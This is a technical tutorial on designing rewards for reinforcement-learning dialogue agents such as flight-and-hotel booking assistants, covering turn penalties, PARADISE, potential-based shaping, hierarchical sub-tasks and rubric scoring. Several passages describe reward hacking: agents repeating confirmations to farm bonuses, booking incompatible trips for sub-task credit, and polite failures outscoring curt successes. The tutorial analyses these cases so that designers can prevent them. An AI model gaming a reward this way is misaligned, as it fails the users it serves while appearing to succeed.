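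In the two sample conversations, the cautious system took nine turns and the quick one took four. Under the common scheme, the five extra turns are worthwhile only if they raise the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. If L is 81 turns, the gap between the rewards for success and failure is 80, and the required improvement falls to 6.25 points. A designer who finds either figure unreasonable can choose a different L.

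Booking a wrong flight is usually worse than booking nothing, so it needs its own reward. Suppose a designer considers a wrong booking after 10 turns as bad as no booking after 110. If each turn subtracts 1, the reward for a wrong booking should be 100 lower than the reward for no booking, for example −100 if no booking earns 0. If a correct booking earns 80, replacing a wrong booking with a correct one adds 180 to the final reward.

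The reward for success and the cost of each turn can change what the assistant learns to do. Suppose reading the details back to the traveller takes one extra turn and corrects a mistake in 4% of conversations. If a correct booking earns 180 more than a wrong one, the extra turn gains 0.04 × 180 = 7.2 on average and costs 1, so the assistant should do it. With +20 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else, the gain is only 0.8, which is less than the cost of the turn, so training would discourage the check.

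### Deciding whether the conversation succeeded

The bonus also depends on judging whether the conversation succeeded. A program can do this only when it has the user's goal, as is the case with simulated users and volunteers who follow an assigned task.

Even then, the program's result can differ from the user's rating. In an example from Su and colleagues, a volunteer was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The volunteer got the number but forgot to ask for the address, and rated the conversation a success, while the program recorded a failure. Neither result is a fair measure of the assistant, which had answered every question the user asked.

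#### Predicting satisfaction

In the late 1990s, Walker and colleagues proposed letting users' satisfaction determine how much success and the various costs should count. Their PARADISE method works as follows:

1. The evaluator lists the details that the system and the caller must exchange, such as the departure city and time, with the correct values for each test scenario.
2. Callers carry out the scenarios and fill in a satisfaction survey.
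3. The evaluator measures how often the details in the conversations match the correct ones, and corrects for matches that could occur by chance. The result, called kappa, is κ = (P(A) − P(E))/(1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the actual rate of agreement and P(E) the rate expected by chance.
4. The evaluator counts costs such as utterances or repairs (utterances spent correcting misunderstandings).
5. Linear regression finds the weights with which success and costs best predict satisfaction. Before this step, the evaluator puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

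The result is a performance function,

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where N is the rescaling, α is the weight on success, and wᵢ is the weight on cost cᵢ.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each of two systems based on the train-timetable pair. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to success and −0.78 to repairs. It dropped the number of utterances, which was almost perfectly correlated with the number of repairs. The quick system scored higher despite getting fewer details right, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

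*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) used such a function as a reward with real callers. Its system, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. In 219 conversations, 73 callers tried a version that chose at random between strategies, such as asking narrow questions or letting the caller lead. Each conversation's predicted satisfaction became its final reward, with no reward on earlier turns. The learning algorithm selected the strategy in which the system leads. Six new callers then held 18 conversations with the trained version, which performed significantly better than the random one. This is a weak test, because a competent designer's choices would also have beaten random ones.

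In the ELVIS function, the speech-recognition score had a weight of 0.54, twice the 0.27 for callers' reports of completing the task. Elapsed time and the numbers of turns were candidate measures, but none appeared in the fitted function. Recognition errors make conversations longer, so the weight on the recognition score may partly reflect the effect of length. Even so, the result does not directly support a fixed penalty per turn.

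The regression also gave a positive weight, 0.15, to the share of utterances that the system rejected because it hadn't understood them. Callers presumably didn't enjoy repeating themselves, but a rejection may have prevented something worse, such as acting on a misheard request. A reward should be based on what causes satisfaction, and a regression only identifies what is correlated with it. ELVIS couldn't exploit this weight because it always rejected utterances by the same rule, but a more flexible agent might have learned to say "I didn't understand" more often.

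The weights may not suit another system either. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan tested a train-timetable system in 80 conversations with 20 people. Half could change how the system asked and confirmed questions. They succeeded in 80% of their conversations, compared with 55% for the others, and were more satisfied. Among people who started with the most cautious settings, those who could change them had a lower recognition score (83% compared with 88%) but were about as willing to use the system again. This comparison is weak because each group had only five people, but it gives some reason not to copy ELVIS's heavy weight on recognition.

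Walker and colleagues themselves warned against applying a function from one system or task to another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that this worked much better for some systems than for others, and that PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users. PARADISE nevertheless remained a widely used baseline for evaluation, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

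#### Asking the user only when unsure

A developer could simply ask each user whether the conversation succeeded. But many real users won't stay to answer, paid volunteers often answer carelessly, and an assistant can learn to win good ratings without giving better service. Su and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the user's answer and to ask only when it was unsure. After each conversation, the system took these steps:

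1. A neural network condensed the conversation into 64 numbers.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process compared those numbers with earlier conversations and estimated the probability that the user would call this one a success. It allowed for some ratings being wrong.
3. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the user. Otherwise it accepted the model's prediction. (It asked more often during the first 50 conversations.)
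4. The assistant received 20 for a success or 0 for a failure, minus the number of turns.

The researchers tested this on a telephone guide to about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England, with paid volunteers as callers. They trained four versions of the system three times each, varying only the method for determining success. The success rates below are based on the callers' own judgements of training conversations 400 to 500.

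| Source of the verdict | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| User's rating, discarding conversations where a goal check disagreed | 85.0% |
| Model trained beforehand on 1,000 simulated conversations | 89.0% |
| User's rating every time | 90.7% |
| Learned model, asking only when unsure | 91.7% |

The last three results are too close to separate statistically. The first version needed about 700 conversations to obtain 500 usable ones. When Su and colleagues continued training the last two versions to 850 conversations, the learned model did better, at 90.9% compared with 87.1%. It required only about 150 ratings per training run, while the other version required one for every conversation.

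The model was much better at recognising successes than failures. Among the conversations where its judgement was used instead of the caller's rating, callers rated 204 as failures, and the model detected only 52% of these. The assistant therefore received the success bonus for almost a hundred conversations that had disappointed the caller. Besides the 150 ratings, the system used 8,565 earlier conversations to train the network that condensed the conversations, though this training didn't need ratings. Because the experiment measured success by callers' ratings, it doesn't show how many callers got everything their instructions required.

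#### Rewarding predicted quality

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, a reward can use *interaction quality*, a rating of how well the conversation is going. Rojas-Barahona trained a neural network on 400 telephone conversations with a bus-timetable system in Pittsburgh. Annotators had rated the quality at each system turn from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The reward for a conversation was

R = −T + 5(q − 1)

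where q is the network's predicted rating. A rating of 5 earns the familiar bonus of 20, a rating of 1 earns nothing, and each point in between is worth five turns.

She compared this reward with the common one in simulation. She trained each agent on 1,000 conversations, tested it on 100, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. When users specified up to four details of their journey, both rewards produced a 99% success rate. With up to six details, predicted quality led to 97% success in an average of 8.9 turns, and the common reward to 81% in 11. The cause of the difference can't be determined from these experiments, but it may be that the common reward gives the same bonus, zero, for every failure, whereas a predicted rating can be higher for a nearly successful conversation than for a hopeless one.

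The advantage disappeared on the Cambridge restaurant task, where the network trained on bus conversations produced a success rate of only 44%, compared with 99% for the common reward. Its results also varied widely between runs. The network relied on the words in the conversation, and Rojas-Barahona expected quality models built on more general features, such as the number of rejected utterances, to transfer better. Even on the bus task, the network predicted the right rating only 55% of the time, averaged across the five ratings.

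#### Checking the final database

Some newer benchmarks for language-model agents check the result directly. In τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent can look up and change the company's records. A program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, with no deduction for a long conversation. Because language models can behave differently each time, the benchmark also estimates the chance that an agent would succeed in all of several attempts at the same task.

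A developer could use the same check as the success reward for a flight-and-hotel assistant by writing down the correct final bookings for each practice conversation. The practice set would need enough conversations that require a booking, because an agent that gives up at once can pass when the airline's rules forbid the change a customer wants. In those cases, the correct final database is the same as the original.

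## Adding rewards for completed sub-tasks

A check on the final database gives 0 both to an assistant that booked the right flight but no hotel and to one that did nothing. Rewarding progress would separate the two. A simple scheme adds 1 each time the traveller confirms a slot, such as the date or the destination. However, the assistant can then earn more reward by confirming the same details repeatedly than by booking the trip.

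### Confirming the same details twice

The flight from Toronto to Los Angeles has five details to confirm: the two cities, the date, the class and the number of people. Suppose an assistant trained with the common scheme (20 for success, 0 for failure, −1 for each turn) reads back all five on its fifth turn and completes the booking on its twentieth. Its return is 20 − 20 = 0, and the sub-task bonus raises this to 5.

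But the assistant could also say "Let me start again", clear the five slots, and read the details back a second time. These two turns bring a penalty of 2 and another bonus of 5, a net gain of 3. With a limit of 60 turns, an assistant that never books anything has time to do this 27 times. It receives 28 × 5 = 140 in bonuses and 59 in turn penalties, so its return is 81.

Agents have found loops like this in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that earned rewards for progress towards a goal while learning to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player that earns an extra reward for getting the ball, so it keeps touching the ball and never tries to score.

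### Taking the bonus back when progress is lost

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns each state a number for how much progress it represents. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, Φ can be the number of confirmed details. With γ = 1, confirming all five earns +5 and clearing them earns −5.

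Over a conversation of T turns, the added rewards, discounted like any others, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of all final states to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent did in between. Starting from any later state s, the sum is −Φ(s). The added rewards therefore lower the value of every action available in s by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

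The table shows the return of four conversations without discounting.

| Conversation | Common scheme | With +1 per confirmation | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books the trip on turn 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Repeats the confirmation 20 times, then books on turn 60 | −40 | 65 | −40 |
| Repeats it 27 times and never books | −59 | 81 | −59 |
| Quits on turn 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the potential, the twenty-turn booking still receives +5 on its fifth turn, when the traveller confirms the details. It loses those 5 points on its last turn, when the potential drops to 0. If the designer left the final potential at 5, a conversation that failed after five confirmations would earn 5 more than one that failed after none, which would change the task. The potential must also drop to 0 when a conversation reaches the turn limit.

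Discounting makes the individual rewards look odd. With γ = 0.95, an assistant that holds five confirmed details loses 0.25 on every turn, because 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25. If it clears them and reconfirms them on the next turn, it loses about 0.49 over the two turns. These losses don't discourage long conversations, because the final deduction of 5 counts for less the later it comes, and the discounted total is still −Φ(s₀).

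Rewarding each slot only once would also end the loop, but the assistant would keep the bonus after a failure. Suppose the airline doesn't fly on the traveller's date. Under the common scheme, the assistant should refuse on its first turn, for a return of −1. With one-time bonuses, it gets a higher return by confirming the five details and refusing on its second turn, for 5 − 2 = 3. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards are the only additions that are safe in general. Any other added reward can make the wrong policy best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

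### What a potential can and cannot speed up

A bonus that always adds up to the same total can still help because it arrives before the final reward. Many algorithms learn *Q-values*, estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving an agent potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as using the potential to set its initial Q-values. The potential therefore serves as an initial estimate of the return from each state.

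The closer Φ(s) is to the best return available from s, the less the agent has to learn. If the two were equal, every best action would have a value of exactly 0 and every other action a negative value, so the agent could choose well by looking one turn ahead. A bad guess slows learning until experience corrects it. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the result to potentials that change over time, so a designer can improve the guess during training.

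Because of this cancellation, a potential without discounting has no effect on language models trained with the basic form of GRPO, which compares the rewards of whole conversations. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the potential adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each of them, and subtracting the group's average removes it. A potential can help only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual turns.

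To make GRPO distinguish between failed trips, a developer has to give partial credit that the agent keeps when the trip fails, and this changes the task. Suppose a complete trip earns a reward of 1 and a flight alone earns 0.5. An assistant can book only the flight, which always works, or try for both bookings, which gets both 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. Trying for both earns 0.4 on average, so the assistant earns more by booking only flights, even though a complete trip still earns more than a failed one. If a flight alone earned 0.1, trying for both would earn more.

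### Giving each sub-task its own policy

Peng and colleagues divided the travel task itself, using a framework called *options* that Sutton, Precup and Singh published in 1999. An option is a multi-step action with three parts, which for booking a flight look like this:

- **Where it can start:** states in which the assistant has not issued the tickets, or in which the destination is far enough away to need a flight.
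- **A policy to follow meanwhile:** asking for and confirming the departure date, the number of seats and so on.
- **A condition for stopping:** the assistant has all the information, has confirmed that it is correct, and is ready to issue the tickets.

Peng and colleagues trained two policies. The top-level policy picks a sub-task, either the flight or the hotel. The low-level policy chooses each message until that sub-task ends, and then the top-level policy picks again. The same low-level policy handles both sub-tasks and receives the name of the current one as an input.

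Each policy has its own reward. The top-level policy receives the reward described earlier for the whole trip and its turns, here called *extrinsic*. The low-level policy receives an *intrinsic* reward from a component called the internal critic, which checks whether the assistant has completed the current sub-task. If a sub-task g takes N turns and leads from state s to state s′, the top-level policy learns to predict

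Q₁(s, g) = (discounted extrinsic reward during those N turns) + γᴺ × (value of the best next sub-task in s′)

Suppose the flight sub-task takes eight turns, γ is 0.95, and the best continuation from there is worth 50. After discounting, the penalties for the eight turns add up to −6.7 and the continuation is worth 50 × 0.95⁸ = 33.2, so choosing the flight sub-task is worth about 26.4. The low-level policy makes the same kind of prediction one message at a time, using intrinsic rewards.

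This shortens both learning problems. The top-level policy might make only two decisions in a twenty-turn conversation, so the final reward has to propagate back through only those two. The low-level policy can learn from a completed flight booking even when the trip booking as a whole fails. The untrained agent that had a one-in-a-million chance of completing a twenty-turn booking would complete a ten-turn sub-task about once in a thousand attempts.

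The two sub-tasks also share a *global state tracker*, which records what the assistant learns in either one. In one sample conversation, a traveller flying from Campinas to Cancún asks for the date of the return flight. The assistant gives 26 September and adds that the hotel check-out is on the same day. Without a shared record, the hotel policy couldn't match its dates to the flights.

### Results on the travel task

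Peng and colleagues had 759 recorded user goals, to which they added constraints linking the flight and the hotel. They compared the hierarchical agent with two scripts and a "flat" agent. The longer script worked through every slot, and the flat agent learned a single policy from the extrinsic reward alone. Both learning agents had the same head start.

| Simulated users | Longer script, success | Flat agent, success | Hierarchical agent, success | Flat agent, average length | Hierarchical agent, average length |
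| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed requirements | 53.5% | 43.7% | 63.2% | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| Flexible about the flight | 38.5% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 52.2 | 44.5 |
| Flexible about the hotel | 34.0% | 34.8% | 62.2% | 49.5 | 42.7 |

The hierarchical agent's advantage over the flat one was largest with flexible users, who may revise a detail partway through the conversation. Its success rate with them was at most about 3 percentage points lower than with inflexible users, while the flat agent's was 9 to 10 points lower. The hierarchical agent also needed fewer conversations to learn, but it still failed with more than a third of simulated travellers.

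Peng and colleagues tested only the two learning agents in the 225 conversations with real people. They left out users who were flexible about the hotel because this group mirrored the users who were flexible about the flight. The hierarchical agent succeeded more often, and the difference was significant over all conversations (p < 0.01). People also rated it as more natural and coherent, probably because it switched between the flight and the hotel much less often.

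The hierarchical agent in the experiment had both a reward for each sub-task and a structure that kept it on one sub-task at a time, and no baseline had only one of these. A flat agent with a potential that counted confirmed slots would have helped show how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

### How much to pay for a sub-task

*Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning*, the successor to Peng and colleagues' paper, gives the sizes of the intrinsic rewards, which the earlier paper omits. In a dialogue with K sub-tasks and a limit of L turns, the agent receives 2L/K for completing a sub-task, −1 for failing one, and −1 for every turn. For a flight and a hotel with a 60-turn limit, each completed booking earns 60, so the two together equal the bonus of 120 for the whole trip.

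In *Structured Hierarchical Dialogue Policy with Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) used separate rewards for a low-level and a top-level policy in tasks such as reserving restaurants in both Cambridge and San Francisco. The low-level policy receives 1 for a finished sub-task and 0 for a failed one. The top-level policy receives K for overall success and 0 for failure. Both also receive −0.05 per turn.

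Multiplying the low-level rewards by 20 gives 20, 0 and −1, which is the common scheme applied to each sub-task separately. As under that scheme, a ten-turn attempt at a sub-task is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 45%, compared with about 15% under the scheme with 60 for success and −1 for failure. The overall bonus of K grows with the number of sub-tasks, so a task with three bookings can take longer than a task with two before success stops being worthwhile. Chen and colleagues were mainly proposing a new neural network for the policies, so their improvement over earlier hierarchical agents is not evidence for these rewards.

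### When every sub-task is finished and the trip is wrong

*Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning* points out that completing every sub-task does not guarantee that the whole task is solved. Fixed rewards for the separate bookings can't rank every trip with matching dates above every trip with mismatched dates, as the matching-dates proof shows.

The damage is greatest when no matching trip exists. Suppose a developer gives a single agent both the reward of 60 for each booking and the final reward of 120 or −60. Ignoring per-turn penalties, an agent that reports the problem gets −60, while one that books an incompatible flight and hotel gets 60 + 60 − 60 = 60. Under the final reward alone, both would get −60. A potential that rose by 60 with each booking would remove this advantage, because the agent would lose the 120 at the end.

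In a hierarchy with separate rewards, the low-level policy never receives the final reward, so it isn't rewarded for matching the hotel dates to the flight unless the hotel's completion condition requires it. The tracker makes the flight date available, but the internal critic has to use it. The designer should therefore define the hotel sub-task as "a room from the day the flight lands, for as many people as there are tickets", not just "a room".

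Even that doesn't cover choices the assistant makes too early. A low-level policy rewarded for finishing the flight sub-task quickly might book the first seat available on the 4th, although every hotel near the airport is full that night. The flight sub-task would count as complete, but the hotel sub-task could not succeed. The top-level policy could repair this only by reopening the flight sub-task, if the airline allows changes. It would be safer for the flight option to end with a proposed flight, and for the assistant to make both bookings together once it has found a compatible flight and hotel.

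### Finding sub-tasks in successful conversations

"Flight" and "hotel" are obvious sub-tasks, but somebody still had to define them, and other jobs divide less neatly. *Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning* describes a way to find the divisions automatically. It looks for *hubs*, states that many successful conversations pass through. If three conversations visit the states

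- s₀, s₁, s₄, s₆, s₉, s₁₀, s₁₃
- s₀, s₂, s₄, s₇, s₉, s₁₁, s₁₃
- s₀, s₃, s₄, s₈, s₉, s₁₂, s₁₃

then s₄, s₉ and s₁₃ are good candidates for subgoals, because all three conversations reach them by different routes.

Real dialogue states rarely repeat so exactly, so the method uses two neural networks. One predicts the next state within a segment of the conversation, or a symbol that ends the segment. The other summarises everything before the segment to give it a suitable starting point. The networks assign a probability to each segment, and the product of these is the probability of the whole segmentation. Training maximises the total probability of all segmentations with at most four segments. Dynamic programming makes this feasible by reusing the results for shorter stretches of the conversation.

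During reinforcement learning, the agent follows one option until the network gives the end symbol a probability of at least 0.2. It then counts the subgoal as reached and picks the next one. In a scripted conversation about a trip from Fort Lauderdale to Pittsburgh, the network placed one boundary after the assistant had quoted the price of the outbound flight, just before the traveller started asking about hotels. It placed another after the assistant had found a return flight, which is where the human designers had ended the flight sub-task.

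The researchers trained the network on 80% of 1,634 successful conversations from a script that succeeded 32.2% of the time. In simulation, the agent with discovered subgoals succeeded in 64.6% of conversations, the agent with human-defined subgoals in 64.9%, and the flat agent in 44.4%. In 196 conversations with 10 people, both hierarchical agents succeeded significantly more often than the flat one, but people rated the agent with human-defined subgoals significantly higher than the one with discovered subgoals. The researchers suggest that the agent with discovered subgoals behaved less consistently because it used a probability threshold to end sub-tasks.

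The paper describes a hub as a state that is common on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones, yet the network learns only from successful paths. A state that every conversation passes through, such as the one just after the greeting, could therefore look like a subgoal. The script also always booked the flight before the hotel, so the network could not learn that the other order works too.

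A language model can also draft a list of sub-tasks from a written description of the job, without recorded conversations. An assistant trained with this list has to be compared with one trained on the final reward alone, using the same number of practice conversations for each, to see whether the list helps. Until then, it is safer to use the list to define the potential than to give the assistant a bonus it keeps for each completed sub-task. If the model includes a useless sub-task, such as asking for the traveller's favourite airline, the potential may slow learning, but the best policy will still ask the question only if it helps with the booking.

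### Measuring progress without sub-tasks

Some tasks have no distinct parts, but designers can still measure how close the agent is to finishing. In *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, Eberhart and McMillan (2021) trained an assistant to help programmers find the right function in a software library. The assistant could ask for a better query, suggest keywords, recommend one function, or show a list. A search engine re-ranked all the functions after each change to the query. During training, the simulated user had a target function, so the program could track that function's rank.

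The basic reward was −1 per turn, with a further −0.3 for showing an unrequested list and −0.5 for showing a full page of documentation. For training, Eberhart and McMillan added 10 for success and up to 5 whenever the target moved up the ranking, in proportion to the improvement. They also subtracted 10 when the assistant ignored a direct request, such as one for the next page, and 1 when the user was unsure how to reply.

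They describe no deduction for a fall in the ranking, so in principle an assistant could gain by letting the target fall and then raising it again. Because of the cap of 5, it could also gain by spreading a rise over several turns. A rise from 200th to 1st place can earn at most 5 in a single jump but might earn 15 over three turns. Using the rank as a potential, with no cap and with a deduction for every fall, would prevent both.

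In 1,000 simulated conversations about a library of 264 functions, the trained assistant averaged −13.3 on the basic reward. A hand-written policy averaged −13.5, which was not significantly different, and a plain search engine that always listed six results averaged −15.0. Four programmers then tried either the trained assistant or the plain search engine on six tasks each. The trained assistant again had the better reward (−12.0 compared with −16.7), but the programmers found the right function in 58% of its conversations, compared with 75% for the search engine.

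Those percentages fit 7 and 9 successes out of 12, so the difference could easily be chance. Eberhart and McMillan attribute it to the number of results the search engine showed, up to 150 functions in 25 turns. However, the basic reward has no term for success, so a programmer who quickly settled on the wrong function would have produced a good score. The experiment also can't show whether the ranking bonus helped, because no version of the assistant trained without it.

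### Rewarding each correct slot

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, return to slots but reward them while the model is still writing. Their system is a language model that produces three things on each turn: a record of what the user wants, a plan for the reply, and the reply. Let G be the set of correct slot values for the turn and P the set that the model has written so far. The reward for understanding the user is

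R = (|G ∩ P| / |G|) × exp(−α × |G \ P| / |G|)

The first factor is the share of correct values that the model has found. The second is a penalty for those still missing, whose severity α controls. If a traveller has given four details and α is 1, the reward rises from 0.12 with one correct value to 0.30 with two, 0.58 with three and 1 with all four. A similar formula rewards the plan and the reply for including the information the user asked for, such as a phone number.

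In this formula, only missing values reduce the reward. A model that lists all four details and invents a fifth still gets a reward of 1. A travel assistant's reward would also need a deduction for invented values, since a made-up seat class can lead to the wrong ticket.

The loop of cancelling and reconfirming can't arise in Du and colleagues' method, because it treats each turn as a separate episode. The model continues a recorded conversation by one turn and is rewarded based on how its answer compares with the recorded one. This makes the reward dense and hard to exploit. But the next turn starts again from the recording, so the model's messages never affect later turns. The model can learn to write down "4 September" correctly, but it can't learn whether asking for the date before the destination leads to shorter conversations.

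Du and colleagues tested the method on MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. The "Inform" metric measures whether the system offers something that meets the user's requirements, and "Success" measures whether it gives all the requested information.

| Training | Inform | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the recorded answers only | 86.0 | 81.8 |
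| Adding the reward for the plan and reply | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| Adding the reward for understanding | 92.1 | 87.5 |
| Adding both | 96.1 | 92.4 |

Both rewards helped, and they helped more together. Some improvement was likely, though, because the rewards count nearly the same things as the two measures. Human ratings provide a more independent check. Six people rated 50 replies on a different set of conversations, recorded for in-car assistants. They found the system's replies more appropriate than those of two strong competitors and about as fluent as those of the better competitor.

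The table compares slot rewards with imitation, not with reinforcement learning from a single reward at the end. The travel experiments are more informative for that comparison because their flat agent learned only from the final result and a penalty for each turn. However, those experiments used small networks that chose from a fixed list of actions. A language model that can already hold a competent conversation may need much less help to reach its first successful booking.

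## Scoring several qualities at once with rules and rubrics

An assistant can book the right flight and hotel and still be rude, misstate the cancellation rules, or take forty messages to do a job that needed fifteen. Rewards for sub-tasks miss these faults because they are tied to stages of the job, while honesty and courtesy matter at every stage. Designers therefore also give separate scores for correctness, honesty, politeness and brevity. They then need a reliable way to measure each quality and a rule for combining the scores into the single number that training maximises.

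### From formulas to separately judged rules

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a model for open-ended chat with a reward that combined three formulas. The first lowered the reward when a message was likely to draw a dull reply such as "I don't know", the second lowered it when a speaker's message resembled their previous one, and the third raised it when a message fitted the conversation so far. The researchers set the weights by hand at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. People who compared whole conversations preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the baseline in 12%. For the general quality of single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%. None of the formulas measured whether a message was true, which matters more for booking than for chat.

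DeepMind's Sparrow, an assistant that answered factual questions, learned from human judgements. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater received one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and recorded whether it did. The researchers used these records to train a model that estimates the probability that the assistant broke a given rule in a given dialogue. Other reward models predicted which of several replies raters would prefer. The reward was the average rule score plus the preference score, with small programmed terms for valid and concise replies. The researchers put the two main scores on a common scale before adding them, so that neither dominated because of its range.

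Asking raters about specific rules made their judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.53 when they judged specific harms and 0.37 when they judged the same dialogues for harm in general. The rule model also beat a classifier trained to detect whether any rule was broken. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

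When Glaese and colleagues trained the model on preferences alone, raters liked its replies more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. It did not improve on rules about stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice, for which the researchers had collected less data. Rules applied to one dialogue at a time also miss faults that appear only across many. For example, an assistant that never insults women scientists may still rarely name one when users ask for notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised the model's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias.

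Sparrow's rule scores covered a whole dialogue. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the type and location of each error. They trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive phrases, one for false sentences, and one for information missing from the full answer. These models gave scores at the end of each phrase, each sentence and the full answer, respectively. On questions that needed long answers, this worked better than a single preference score for the whole answer. Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter, while giving it less made them longer and more complete. In the booking example, a false statement about check-in would lower the reward at that sentence without affecting the score of the polite sentence next to it.

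### Rubrics scored by a judge model

Language models have since taken over much of the judging. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model labelled each criterion, and the researchers gave the labels weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns,

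R = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. In another version, the judge model receives the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

The second version did better overall. The researchers tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
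| --- | --- |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but much of the improvement depended on a good reference answer. In related experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

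### Adding the scores

In a task with tools, a program can check some of the criteria. Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PARL-MT*, trained language models to call functions over several turns, for example to look up and change an airline reservation. Each action earns

r = α₁·(correct format) + α₂·(valid function call) + α₃·(success) − λ

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The format term checks that the output has the required tags, the function-call term checks the function's name and arguments, and the success term checks that the call brought the database to the right state. The cost λ discourages long runs.

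The sizes of these terms matter because the agent can earn format and function-call points on every action. Suppose format and function-call points are worth 0.1 each, success is worth 1 and λ is 0.1. Looking up the same flight ten times earns 1.0, while completing a booking in three calls earns 1.3. If λ were at least 0.2, repeated lookups would not increase the total reward.

On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that checks the final database, PARL-MT raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 16.6 to 23.9. Chai and colleagues also trained a standard GRPO baseline with the same reward, and it reached 19.0. The further gain to 23.9 comes from their main proposal, in which the model summarises its progress before each action. Their experiments don't compare this reward with a simpler one.

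A more general weakness of weighted sums is that points for easy criteria can make up for failing an important one. Suppose a travel assistant's rubric gives 3 points for a correct booking and 1 point each for five courtesies: greeting the traveller by name, thanking them, acknowledging their preferences, offering more help, and wishing them a good trip. The table shows the scores of three conversations under this rubric, under a version that gives 6 points for the booking, and under a *gate* that sets the original rubric's score to zero if the booking is wrong.

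| Conversation | Booking worth 3 | Booking worth 6 | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct booking, one courtesy | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Wrong hotel night, five courtesies | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Wrong hotel night, one courtesy | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |

With 3 points for the booking, the polite failure scores higher than the curt success. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts: the curt success, the polite failure and two curt failures. The average score is 0.34, so the polite failure has an advantage of +0.28 and the curt success only +0.16. The update makes both more likely, but it favours the polite failure, which leaves the traveller without a room.

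*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with weighted rubrics. The researchers scored the trained model in two ways. *Coverage* used detailed criteria for each case, like those in training. *Appropriateness* used separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
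| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

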